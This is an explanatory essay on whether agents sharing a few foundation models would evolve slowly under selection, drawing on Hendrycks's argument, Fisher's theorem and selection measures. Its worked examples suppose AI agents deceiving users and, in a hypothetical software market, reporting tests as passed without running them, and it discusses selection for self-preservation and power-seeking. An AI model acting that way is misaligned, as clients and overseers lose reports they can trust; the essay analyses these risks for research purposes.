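# Shared foundation models and the supply of heritable variation for selection among AI agents

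## The argument that shared base models slow selection

An AI agent is a program that uses a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, to work through a task in many steps. The program sends the model a request, the model's output specifies an action such as a web search or a file edit, and the program carries out the action and returns the result to the model. A company that sells an agent can rent or download a base model, also called a foundation model, instead of training its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a foundation model as a large model pre-trained on broad data that people can repurpose for many applications. A very large number of agents can therefore use the same base model.

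Some writers on AI risk expect natural selection among AI agents, as users copy the ones that do well and drop the rest. They fear that the survivors will have traits nobody wanted. But natural selection needs heritable differences between individuals, and a theorem Ronald Fisher published in 1930 relates the speed of adaptation to the size of those differences. If most agents are the same few models with superficial changes, selection among them should apparently be slow.

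### What can differ between agents on one model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine what output it gives for an input. A developer can change the weights afterwards by fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on examples of the wanted behaviour. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run such an "open-weight" model, fine-tune it and maintain the result as a separate descendant, or fork. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so their customers mostly work on the scaffold, which is the code, tools, memory and instructions that turn a model into an agent. The scaffold includes the system prompt, a text that sets out the model's role and rules and that the model receives before every request.

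Two hypothetical companies sell customer-service agents to online shops, and both rent the same base model. In its system prompt, the first company tells its agent to refund any purchase under 50 dollars without argument, and its scaffold connects the agent to the shop's order records. In its own prompt, the second company tells its agent to ask for proof of purchase and offer a voucher before giving a refund, and its agent cannot see the orders. Shoppers see two products with different names and different behavior, but both run on identical weights.

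Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a simple experimental version of this arrangement. Each population had twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, and the system prompt was all that a new agent inherited from its parent.

### Lewontin's conditions

The theory of natural selection is not restricted to organisms. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual test in 1970, and Boudry and Friederich restate its three conditions in *The Selfish Machine?*: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). In 1985 Lewontin reworded the conditions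 more abstractly, again without mentioning DNA, as three principles that are each necessary and together sufficient.

In AI, the individuals are agents, and a variant is a type of agent, defined by everything that gets copied when someone copies it. A variant's fitness is the rate at which people or other programs copy it, keep it in use or build on it, relative to other variants. Choices by developers, consumers and regulators affect that rate because they influence which models people use, ban or copy, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out.

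A simulation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) meets the three conditions without any assistant reproducing. It models 512 users, each with an AI assistant that plays cooperation games on the user's behalf in groups of 4 or 64. The users start with different preferences about which model to run and what "attitude", or general direction, to give it. After the games, users compare results in pairs, and a user whose assistant did badly tends to switch to the model and attitude of someone whose assistant did better. Users copy only the model and attitude, not the assistant's detailed strategy, because even its owner typically cannot see that strategy. The simulation therefore has variation (in model and attitude), inheritance (by imitation) and a difference in fitness (the payoff).

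### Variation in Hendrycks's argument

The best-known case that AI agents will meet these conditions is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the most influential future agents will therefore probably be selfish. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends.

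Hendrycks argues that inheritance, which he calls retention, happens easily among AI agents. Developers customise earlier versions of an agent, agents imitate other agents, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and datasets that worked before. In his account, differences in fitness also arise easily, because an agent is more likely to spread if it is useful, merely seems useful, or is hard to switch off.

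Hendrycks discusses variation at more length and cites Fisher's theorem, which the paper words as "the rate of adaptation is directly proportional to the variation". The theorem itself covers only the heritable part of the variance in fitness. Hendrycks uses it as one of several reasons to expect a varied population of AI agents, not to calculate how fast they will evolve. The argument is that a population with many kinds of agent adapts better when conditions change and is less exposed to a single failure, so it tends to spread. Hendrycks compares this with a farmer who plants several strains of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop.

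The other reasons have to do with demand. Individuals who want an assistant will fine-tune a generic model for their own needs, militaries will run their own large projects, and corporations will want agents that maximise profit. Hendrycks expects these different uses to produce "a wide variation across the AI population". In a scenario Hendrycks labels as fictional, companies give their agents custom goals and side-constraints such as "don't break the law", while less scrupulous companies write "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents under the looser rule have more options and generally do better, so they spread.

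It matters whether this variation lies in the base models or in how they are customised. The two companies in the scenario could be running the same base model with instructions that differ by one line. Assistants fine-tuned from the same generic model also share an origin, while a military's own model might share nothing with the rest. Hendrycks counts all of these as variation without saying how much each contributes. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of the debate for general readers, Boudry (2025) places the variation between the base models (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini) and the inheritance in their successive generations. That gives far fewer variants than a world of customised agents would contain.

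Hendrycks considers a world with a single dominant system. The same paper opens with a story in which one laboratory, "OpenMind", finds a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it to everyone at a reasonable price, so that its researchers' good intentions shape most or all advanced agents. Hendrycks calls this story highly improbable. According to the review answers in the AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* chapter, if there are multiple AIs, they will "almost certainly vary", for instance because markets demand different things.

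In lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks considers how much variation there is as well as whether it exists. He treats the danger as a matter of degree and writes that the intensity of evolution depends on competition and variation, which are "likely both high!" He adds that adaptation will probably be fast, since new versions may appear from one second to the next.

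The philosophers Boudry and Friederich find the argument unconvincing as it stands, partly because it does not explain what would supply new variation. (Their main reply is that people steer the evolution of AI, much as breeders steer that of livestock.) They point out that Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, which a population can satisfy strongly or barely. In the clearest biological cases, mutation and recombination supply abundant new variation, and copying is accurate but not perfect. In marginal cases, members of a population multiply at different rates but nothing generates new differences, and they give most computer viruses as an example. They find no clear answer in Hendrycks to whether copying errors or deliberate changes by designers would play the part of mutation among AI systems, or whether the changes would be small or large.

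### The opposing argument in premises

Someone can accept Hendrycks's theory, Fisher's theorem included, and still reject the estimate that variation is high. The resulting argument runs as follows.

1. The heritable variance in fitness within a population (the spread in fitness that descendants inherit) sets the rate at which the population adapts.
2. Most AI agents run on a few base models.
3. Agents on the same base model differ little in ways that their descendants inherit and that affect how widely they spread.

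Therefore, selection among AI agents is slow.

The first premise is Fisher's theorem. In its standard form, given in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, provided there is no mutation and the population is infinitely large. It is an open question whether a result about genes can help predict the evolution of software. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) addresses this question for systems that design their own successors.

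The usual argument for the second premise is cost. Only well-resourced organisations can afford to train a cutting-edge model, and larger models keep bringing returns, so such models are few. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects that, if the trend continues, a small number of similar models will power many of the world's agents. A LessWrong forum post, *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), predicts that the most intelligent model will take ten times as much computing power to train as the tenth most intelligent, leaving little room for anything but a monopoly or an oligopoly. It adds that the important second-rank models will probably borrow heavily from the leaders or be trained directly on their outputs.

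The argument also requires the few base models to be close to one another in fitness, or nearly all agents to be built on one of them already. Three base models that differed greatly in fitness would still give selection plenty of variation to act on, at least until one of them had displaced the others.

The argument depends most on its third premise, because two agents can share a model and still behave very differently, as the two customer-service agents do. Suppose the second company loses business and copies its rival's agent. It copies a page of instructions and a connection to a database. Everything the model acquired in training, such as its knowledge, its habits of reasoning and the requests it refuses, was already the same in both agents and does not change. According to the third premise, this shared part accounts for nearly all of an agent's success or failure.

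*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) offers some support for the argument, stating that heritable variation is "not naturally present in modern AI systems". Kruijssen reasons that a single monolithic model cannot generate variation by itself, and that training many models to minimise the same error on the same data makes them more alike. Selection also reduces variation in living populations by removing less fit types, but mutation and recombination replenish it. Models do not usually have offspring that combine the parameters of two parents, and a random change to a well-trained model normally makes it worse. However, Kruijssen is writing about machine-learning models in general, not about agents that share a base model and differ in their scaffolds.

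No author appears to have stated all three premises together with the conclusion. The argument is a reconstruction from two bodies of writing that rarely overlap. The evolutionary literature supplies the link between variance and the speed of selection. The literature on monoculture, meaning a population in which most agents run on the same base model or on very few, supplies the claim that agents are alike. Writers on monoculture mostly regard this sameness as a hazard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, for example, discusses shared models under the heading of correlated failures, where one flaw shows up in many agents at once.

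### From slow selection to safety

Hendrycks worries that traits such as deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power will spread because agents with them leave more descendants than agents without them. If selection is slow, those traits spread slowly too, and the population stays close to what the developers of the base models trained. A monoculture would then protect against harmful evolution, whatever its other dangers.

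The closest thing to a full statement of this view is a short blog post, *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (Millidge, 2023). Millidge, an AI researcher and cofounder of the company Zyphra, shares Hendrycks's fear and thinks that long-run human survival depends heavily on keeping evolution from acting on large AI populations. He considers how to restrict each ingredient of evolution. For population, his ideal is a single AI system whose aims match human interests, and the next best is a number of small foundation models that power the whole economy. For variation, he writes that "copies of an original AI system are fine", but he wants to resist the commercial drive to specialise AI systems for small gains in efficiency, which a high concentration of models counteracts. He considers selection the hardest to restrict because AI systems could copy themselves so easily.

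Millidge argued in April 2023 that the population was still centralised and market-driven evolution still weak. Millidge wanted it to stay that way because a few dominant firms can afford the extra cost of making their systems safe, whereas firms in full competition cannot. The post does not mention Fisher's theorem. Millidge added that if one system is to dominate, it must be aligned, meaning that people would endorse its aims. Slow selection does not remove a harmful trait that every copy already has from training.

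The LessWrong post reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of computing. Its author believes that if many equally intelligent agents, drawn at random from all possible designs, had to compete for scarce resources, ruthless ones would probably win. But because training is expensive, developers will explore only a tiny fraction of those designs, and the first superintelligence will most likely be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT.

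Both posts make an exception for agents. Millidge observes that foundation models are centralising while "agents are decentralizing". *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* allows that people could still create the ruthless contest by releasing agents onto the internet, each consisting of a scaffold and "a virus-like system prompt". Such agents could all run on one base model and still compete through differences in the text and code around it, which the third premise treats as small.

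## What Fisher's theorem proves

Fisher published the theorem in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In its original wording, "the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time" equals "its genetic variance in fitness at that time". Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Fisher compared the result with the second law of thermodynamics. He explained it so obscurely that geneticists disagreed for four decades about what it meant, and many concluded that it held only under very special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that it was correct and that nearly everyone had misread it.

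Much of the difficulty comes from sexual reproduction. For things that people copy whole, such as computer programs, a simple version of the theorem takes only a few lines to prove.

### A proof for copied types

Suppose that a population contains several types and that every individual leaves exact copies of itself. Let pᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to type i. Let wᵢ be that type's fitness, meaning the number of copies an average member leaves in the next round, counting the original if it survives. The mean fitness M is the average of the fitnesses, weighted by the shares:

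M = Σ pᵢwᵢ

In one round, each type multiplies by its own fitness and the whole population multiplies by M. The new share of type i is therefore

pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ / M

Types with above-average fitness gain share and the others lose it. If each type's fitness stays the same, the new mean is

M′ = Σ pᵢ′wᵢ = (Σ pᵢwᵢ²) / M

Subtracting the old mean gives

M′ − M = (Σ pᵢwᵢ² − M²) / M

The expression in brackets is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance. So one round of selection changes mean fitness by

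M′ − M = Var(w) / M

This is algebra and assumes no biology. In *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Ewens and Lessard (2015) explain that the theorem for sexual organisms has the same form, but with a narrower kind of variance and a narrower kind of change. They add that the division by the mean disappears when time is continuous rather than split into separate generations.

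### An example with two base models

Suppose each agent runs on one of two base models, A or B. Agents on A have a fitness of 1.00 and agents on B have a fitness of 1.10, so B's agents leave 10% more copies per generation. A generation is one round in which users decide which agents to keep, copy or drop.

Suppose A has 90% of the agents and B has 10%. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 1.01. The variance in fitness is 0.9 × (1.00 − 1.01)² + 0.1 × (1.10 − 1.01)² = 0.0009, so mean fitness should rise by 0.0009 / 1.01, or about 0.0009. Counting the agents directly gives the same answer, since B's share grows to 0.11 / 1.01, or 10.89%, and the new mean is 1.0109.

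| Share of agents on B | Mean fitness | Variance in fitness | Gain in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1.010 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 1.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 90% | 1.090 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| 100% | 1.100 | 0 | 0 |

B is 10% fitter than A in every row, but the gain at equal shares is about 24 times the gain when B has only 1% of the agents. The theorem therefore supports one part of the monoculture argument, that a population running almost entirely on one model improves slowly through selection, even when a better model is already present in small numbers.

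The size of the fitness difference matters more than the shares, because the variance depends on its square. If B were only 1% fitter than A, the variance at equal shares would be 0.000025, a hundredth of the figure in the table. The number of models does not appear in the formula, and fifty base models with equal fitness have no variance in fitness. The calculation would be the same if A and B were two system prompts on a single base model.

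### Why Fisher's variance is additive

In sexual organisms, a parent passes on only half of its genes, which combine with genes from the other parent, so a combination that served the parent well may break up. Fisher therefore counted only the part of the variance that comes from the separate effects of genes, added together. Geneticists now call this the additive genetic variance.

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, explains the additive variance in fitness with a graph. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A1 and A2. Each individual carries two copies of the gene, so it can have zero, one or two copies of A1. The graph plots fitness against that number and shows the best-fitting straight line, with more weight given to the more common combinations. The variance along the line is the additive part. Any remaining variance comes from points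 that lie off the line.

In one of Grafen's examples, individuals with two, one and no copies of A1 have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. The total variance in fitness is 0.0120, of which a straight line fitted to fitness against the number of copies accounts for 0.0114. Mean fitness is 1, so the theorem gives a gain of 0.0114 in the first year. The simulated mean rises by 0.0074 if individuals mate at random and by 0.0220 if they self-fertilise. Selection contributes 0.0114 in both cases, and the rest of the change arises because the two mating systems combine the same genes differently.

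For agents, the distinction depends on how people copy them. When someone copies a complete agent, the copy inherits the model, prompt and tools together, along with the combination's full effect on fitness. But a developer may take only the prompt and use it with another model. If the prompt did well because it suited the first model, it will lose some of its advantage, much as mating breaks up a good combination of genes.

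Differences in fitness that come from luck do not count in either case. An agent may spread because its first customer happened to be a large company, but its copies do not inherit that customer.

### Price's reading

Earlier readers had taken Fisher's "rate of increase in fitness" to mean the total change in mean fitness. According to Price, Fisher meant only the part of the change that natural selection causes. Price wrote the total as a sum:

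total change in mean fitness = change due to selection + change due to the environment

The change in mean fitness due to selection always equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so selection by itself never lowers mean fitness. The change due to the environment can be positive or negative, and it can be large enough to cancel the increase from selection.

Fisher used "environment" broadly, to cover climate, crowding and other species. He also included the make-up of the population itself, because each gene acts alongside all the others. Selection can therefore change the environment in a way that cancels its own effect. *The purpose of adaptation*, a paper on Fisher's view of design in nature, gives selfish behaviour as an example. Each individual does better by being selfish, so selfish individuals multiply, and the direct effect is a rise in average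 fitness. But everyone then has more selfish neighbours, which lowers the fitness of every type, and average fitness falls overall. Hendrycks's selfish agents could spread in the same way without violating Fisher's theorem.

Price concluded that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Fisher had not claimed otherwise. In the same 1930 book, as Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, points out, Fisher gave a fuller equation for the total change. With V for the additive genetic variance, it reads

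dM/dt = V − D − M/C

Here D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C is the effect of crowding, with C a constant. Fitness in this equation is a growth rate, so a population of steady size has a mean fitness of zero. No species can keep its mean fitness far above zero for long without overrunning the earth, or far below zero without dying out. So over long periods, losses must roughly balance the gains from selection. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, describes this balance as a kind of conservation principle, in which each improvement is typically offset by an equal loss to competitors that have also improved.

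### The dispute over its importance

Price thought the theorem correct but less important than Fisher believed, mainly because the standard of fitness changes from one moment to the next. Warren Ewens, a mathematical population geneticist who published a full proof in 1989, judged that the theorem "does not provide the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed". Ewens and Lessard later rejected the two usual descriptions of the partial change, as the change due to gene frequencies and as the change due to natural selection, and took a negative view of the theorem's long-term relevance. According to Barak, in *A Historical Study on Ronald Aylmer Fisher's "Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection"*, Ewens argued in 2024 that the theorem is flawed and should disappear from the scientific literature.

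Selection changes how common each gene is, which often changes how much each gene contributes to fitness. Fisher attributes the change in frequencies to selection but the change in contributions to the environment, even though selection caused both.

Grafen (2018) replies that the theorem's purpose was to separate selection from everything else. Fisher's book opens, "Natural Selection is not Evolution." Grafen also shows that the total change in mean fitness can hide selection completely. In another simulation, the relative fitnesses are the same as in the example above, but the population size is fixed, so mean fitness is exactly 1 every year. Over five years of random mating, A1 still rises from 40% to 58.5% of the gene copies. Selection raises mean fitness by about 0.011 a year, and crowding cancels nearly all of that increase.

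In many populations of agents, mean fitness probably can't rise. If agents compete for a fixed number of users, and fitness means success relative to the average agent, then mean fitness stays at 1 by definition, however quickly one variant replaces another.

Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, defends the theorem by deriving it from a more general result, the Price equation. For the average of any trait z,

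change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(wδ)] / M

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness with the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term, E(wδ), is the average difference δ between offspring and parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. If the trait is the heritable part of fitness, the covariance becomes the additive genetic variance. Fisher's theorem keeps this term and sets E(wδ) aside. Queller accepts that this makes the theorem inexact as an account of total change, but thinks the gain in simplicity and scope justifies the omission.

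Queller compares selection to generals who always fight the last war. When a population has too many females, mothers who produce more sons have more grandchildren, and the theorem captures that advantage. But the extra sons then compete with one another, so the actual gain is smaller. Preparing for the last war still improves armies over time, and Queller believes Fisher had this kind of improvement in mind.

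Crow (2002) takes a middle position in *Here's to Fisher, Additive Genetic Variance, and the Fundamental Theorem*, arguing that Fisher's statement is not exact, and so not really a theorem, but that it expresses a great deal about evolution in a few words. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, thinks the two camps can't be reconciled and recommends understanding both.

Grafen's and Queller's reading of the theorem seems right for the monoculture argument, which is about how strongly selection is sorting agents at present. There is more reason to share Ewens's doubts when predicting what the population will look like in five years.

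### When fitness depends on the population

The proof above assumed that each type's fitness stays the same. That's unrealistic for agents. For example, a negotiating agent's success depends on which other agents it meets. Baez (2021) proves a version without this assumption in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. In his version, each type's growth rate may depend on the numbers of all the types, but each type still copies itself exactly.

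Baez's version concerns how fast the population's make-up changes, instead of how fast mean fitness rises. A type's share grows or shrinks, in proportion to its size, at a rate equal to the gap between its fitness fᵢ and the mean. The average of the squared gaps is the variance in fitness. It follows that

Σ (dpᵢ/dt)² / pᵢ = Var(f)

The left-hand side is the square of a standard measure of how fast a set of shares is changing. So the variance determines how fast the shares change at each moment, even when mean fitness is falling, and the shares don't change when the variance is zero.

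Grafen's hawk-dove example shows the difference. Hawks fight over a resource, while Doves share it with each other and retreat from Hawks. With Grafen's payoffs and 10% Hawks, a Hawk has 7.125 offspring on average and a Dove has 6.125, before crowding scales these numbers down. The population mean is 6.225. Hawks therefore become more common, and they meet and injure each other more often. When Hawks reach half of the population, both types have 5.625 offspring. Selection has lowered the mean by 0.6 and reduced the variance in fitness to zero, so the shares stop changing.

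### A measurement in wild animals

Few researchers have measured the heritable variance in fitness of a natural population, because doing so requires family trees and complete life histories for large numbers of individuals. The largest attempt, *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022), combined studies of 19 populations of birds and mammals, including red deer on the Isle of Rum and meerkats in the Kalahari. The studies had run for 11 to 63 years and covered 249,430 individuals. The researchers measured an animal's fitness as the number of offspring it produced in its lifetime, which for many was zero. They used the family trees to separate the effect of genes from those of mothers, year of birth and other influences.

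Relative fitness is an animal's number of offspring divided by the average. Estimates of its variance ranged from 0.003 to 0.497 across populations, with a median of 0.100 and a mean of 0.185 (95% credible interval 0.088 to 0.303). A variance of 0.100 implies that selection alone would raise mean fitness by 10% per generation. Only about half of the populations showed clear evidence of a variance above zero.

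These figures are high compared with earlier studies, which had a median of 0.0225. The two base models at equal shares have a variance in relative fitness of only about 0.0023. To match the median animal population in these figures, agents on one model would have to spread almost twice as fast as agents on the other.

Genes accounted for only about 3% of the variance in fitness on average, but selection could still be fast because the total variance was so large. Similarly, an observer who sees some AI agents succeed and others fail would need to know how much of that difference their copies inherit to judge how fast selection could act. Even a small inherited fraction could be enough for fast selection if the total variance is large.

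None of the 19 populations grew as the gains from selection alone would imply. Bonnet and colleagues infer that mutation, migration or a worsening environment cancelled the gains, as Price's reading allows. They did not measure these losses directly, so variance estimates that are too high could also explain some of the gap.

### What does not follow from the theorem

Agents can behave differently without differing in fitness. In the hawk-dove game, Hawks and Doves behave as differently as the game permits, but once the population settles at half of each, the variance in fitness is zero. The two customer-service agents with different refund policies would also be equally fit if shops kept and copied both at the same rate. Conversely, changing one line of a prompt could greatly affect how widely an agent spreads. So a test of how similar agents' outputs are doesn't measure the quantity in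 the theorem.

A trait can also spread much faster than mean fitness rises. Suppose model B's agents deceive their users and model A's do not. When B has 10% of the agents, mean fitness rises by about 0.09% in one generation, while the share of deceptive agents rises by 0.89 percentage points. After 23 generations, half of all agents are deceptive, but mean fitness has risen by only 4% in total.

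The heritable variance in fitness does limit how fast any trait can spread through selection, as Bonnet and colleagues note. For copied types, the most a trait's average can move in one generation, measured in standard deviations of the trait, is the standard deviation of relative fitness. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, making a population uniform enough to cut its variance in fitness to a hundredth lowers this limit only to a tenth. Uniformity therefore lowers the limit on traits much less than it lowers the rise in mean fitness, and the limit on traits matters more for Hendrycks's worry about deception and power-seeking.

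The current rate of gain also doesn't predict later rates. With B at 10%, extrapolating the current gain over 23 generations gives a rise in mean fitness of about 0.02. The actual rise is twice that, because the variance grows as the shares become more equal. Once B has taken over completely, the gain is zero. Queller points out that the equation can't simply be applied repeatedly, because it has no rule for calculating the next generation's variance, and recommends it for short-term prediction.

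### The first premise as an identity and as a forecast

The first premise of the monoculture argument was that the heritable variance in fitness sets the rate at which a population adapts. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for AI agents as well as for animals, and no experiment on agents could refute it. Anyone who knows the variants, their shares of the population and their fitness can calculate how far selection will shift the population in the current generation. But "adapts" has to mean the change that selection causes, or the change in the population's make-up, because the total change in mean fitness can be zero or negative.

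Fisher's theorem can't by itself support a forecast that selection among AI agents will be slow. Hancock, in *Fisher, Fitness, and the Fundamentals of Population Genetics*, states the usual inference that if individuals hardly differ in fitness, any later rise in fitness must be slow or absent. This is right for the next generation, but it is right for the tenth only if the variance is still low by then.

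The variance can rise in several ways. The proof assumes that types copy themselves exactly, so it leaves out mutation and any new variant a developer might release. A new variant adds little variance while it is rare, but it spreads if it is fitter than the rest. In the example, the variance grows 25-fold as B goes from 1% of the agents to half. A change in conditions can also make a difference between agents affect fitness when it didn't before. If a regulator began to fine shops for slow refunds, the two customer-service agents would no longer be equally successful, even though nobody had altered either of them.

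Biologists have the same trouble with forecasts. Diamant reports in *Evolutionary and Ecological Processes Determining the Properties of the G Matrix* that Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther found in 2024 that the theorem can't be used to infer how fast a population will respond to a changing environment. Mutation, chance and environmental fluctuations counteract selection, but they also generate heritable variance in fitness. A population can therefore have plenty of this variance with no increase in its average fitness.

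The theorem gives a rate per generation, but people usually measure slowness in months or years. B needs 23 generations to go from 10% of the agents to half. That takes 23 years if companies choose their agents once a year, but only 23 hours if a program compares agents every hour and copies the better ones, even though the variance at the start is equally low in both cases.

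## Selection pressure and response to selection

According to the argument about shared base models, selection among AI agents is slow. Calling it "weak" would be ambiguous, because biologists and game theorists use "weak selection" for several different quantities, and making agents more alike lowers only some of them.

In a hypothetical market, clients hire agents to write software, pay for each finished task and rarely check how it was done. An agent that reports its tests as passed without running them finishes more tasks. Clients therefore keep and copy such agents at a rate of 1.10 per generation, against 1.00 for agents that run their tests. At the start, every agent is a copy of one variant that always runs its tests.

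### The selection gradient

The selection gradient measures how steeply fitness changes with a trait. *Parasite management in aquaculture exerts selection on salmon louse behaviour* defines it as the slope of a straight line relating relative fitness to the trait. With z for the trait and w now standing for relative fitness, the slope is

β = Cov(w, z) / Var(z)

If z is 1 for an agent that skips its tests and 0 for one that runs them, the gradient is the difference in relative fitness between the two, about 0.10. Theorists also define the gradient without a fitted line. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, use the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the average trait. This is the proportional change in mean fitness per unit of a small shift in the average trait.

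No agent in the current market skips its tests, so the first formula divides zero by zero and there is no line to fit. Theorists solve this problem by working out how a rare mutant would fare. For a population of identical individuals, *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* compares a rare mutant's success with that of the residents, then takes the slope of the difference at the residents' own trait value. By the same reasoning, the market already has a gradient of 0.10 for skipping tests. Nobody could find this out by observing the market, so someone would have to release or simulate a few agents that skip their tests and see how they did.

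Researchers often rescale the gradient to compare traits measured in different units. *Fast and behavior-selective exploitation of a marine fish targeted by anglers* uses a version in which 0.5 means that doubling the trait raises fitness by 50%, and which does not depend on how much the trait varies. Another common version multiplies the gradient by the trait's standard deviation, so it falls as a population becomes more uniform, even if the trait's effect on fitness stays the same. A low published figure for the "strength of selection" can therefore mean either that the trait has little effect on fitness or that individuals vary little in that trait.

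### The response

Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold separated the two ideas in a paper that biologists still use as their guide to measuring selection. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, wrote that selection acts on observable traits whatever their genetic basis, while the evolutionary response depends on genetic variation. Lande's equation connects them. As Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) write it,

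Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one generation. For a single trait, G is its heritable variance, so the response is the heritable variance times the gradient. In the uniform market the response is 0 × 0.10 = 0. If half of the agents skipped their tests, the variance would be 0.25 and the share that skip would rise by 2.4 percentage points in the next generation.

Plant and animal breeders divide the same change differently. In the breeder's equation, which Queller derives from the Price equation, the response is the selection differential times the heritability. The selection differential is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population. Heritability is the fraction of the trait's variance that is heritable. In *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides*, Shuster,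 Pyzyna and colleagues (2018) illustrate the differential with pests that survive a poison. The survivors are more resistant on average than the population was before. If every pest were equally resistant, there would be no difference, however much poison the farmer used. The differential therefore depends on variation, so it is a poor measure of selection pressure in a population without any.

When several traits vary, G becomes a table of their heritable variances and covariances. For two traits, the equation that Queller gives reduces to

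Δz̄₁ = β₁Var(g₁) + β₂Cov(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the heritable parts of the traits. Even if β₁ is zero, the first trait changes if it tends to occur together with a second trait that selection favours. Suppose clients started checking the tests, so that skipping them no longer paid. A new base model might still be cheaper to run and, for unrelated reasons, more inclined to skip tests. Clients would switch to it for the price, and skipped tests would spread.

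An increase in skipped tests doesn't prove that the market rewards skipping, because skipping may be correlated with another trait that the market rewards. Stinchcombe and colleagues point out that selection gradients can separate direct selection on a trait from selection on correlated traits, but only for measured traits. The alternative is to estimate the heritable covariance between one trait and fitness. This doesn't require identifying the other traits, but it can't show which of them caused the change.

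### The opportunity for selection

The geneticist James Crow wanted to know how much selection could take place in a population, whichever traits were responsible. Crow (1958), in *Some Possibilities for Measuring Selection Intensities in Man*, proposed the variance in fitness divided by the square of its mean:

I = V / M²

Crow called this the Index of Total Selection, but most later authors call it the opportunity for selection. If offspring inherited fitness perfectly, mean fitness would rise by the fraction I in one generation, so I is an upper limit on the fractional rise per generation.

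Selection can achieve far less than the limit allows. Crow estimated I for American women aged 45 to 49, counting girls who died before adulthood as having no children. It was about 2.6 for women who reached that age by 1910 and 2.1 for those who reached it by 1950. An index of 2.1 would let mean fitness more than triple in a generation if all variation in fitness were heritable, but much of the variation in survival and fertility comes from environment and accident. Crow added that most of the selection that acts on genes only maintains the status quo, for example by removing harmful mutations as they arise.

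Chance alone produces some variance in the number of offspring, as *Null models for the Opportunity for Selection* stresses. Suppose identical agents are copied at random, once each on average. The number of copies per agent then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the opportunity for selection, I, is 1. Some agents would be copied three or four times and others not at all, but the copies would inherit none of these differences. Uniformity therefore removes the heritable part of the opportunity for selection but leaves the part due to chance.

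### Selection intensity in game theory

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when individuals imitate others who do better. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, pick two individuals at random and let the first adopt the second's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(π₂ − π₁)))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two payoffs. The parameter κ is the intensity of selection, and it sets how strongly success biases imitation. (Most authors write it as β, the same letter as the gradient.) At κ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At very high κ the individual with the lower payoff practically always copies the other, and never the reverse.

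*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, which simulates 512 users who copy each other's assistants, uses this rule with κ = 1 and payoffs between 0 and 1. Even a user with the lowest possible payoff who meets one with the highest switches only 73% of the time. At that intensity, when the assistants played in groups of 64, between 9% and 19% of users ended up with a cooperative attitude, depending on the game. The paper also tries κ = 0.25 and κ = 4, which change the 73% to 56% and 98%. Higher intensity generally left fewer cooperative users, but in one shared-resource game played in groups of four, it raised total payoffs because more users switched to a Gemini model that did well there even with a selfish attitude.

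The intensity of selection depends on both the size of the rewards and how people respond to them. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the intensity by that factor. If clients paid twice as much for every finished task, selection would become twice as intense in this sense, even if all the agents were identical.

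*Evolutionary game theory* (2009) distinguishes two reasons game theorists call selection weak. The game may have little effect on who reproduces, or it may have a large effect but the mutant and the existing type play such similar strategies that their payoffs are nearly equal. Uniformity among agents makes selection weak only for the second reason. Even if clients in the software market are extremely quick to copy whichever agent earns more, they may have no different agent to copy.

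### One variant that cuts the corner

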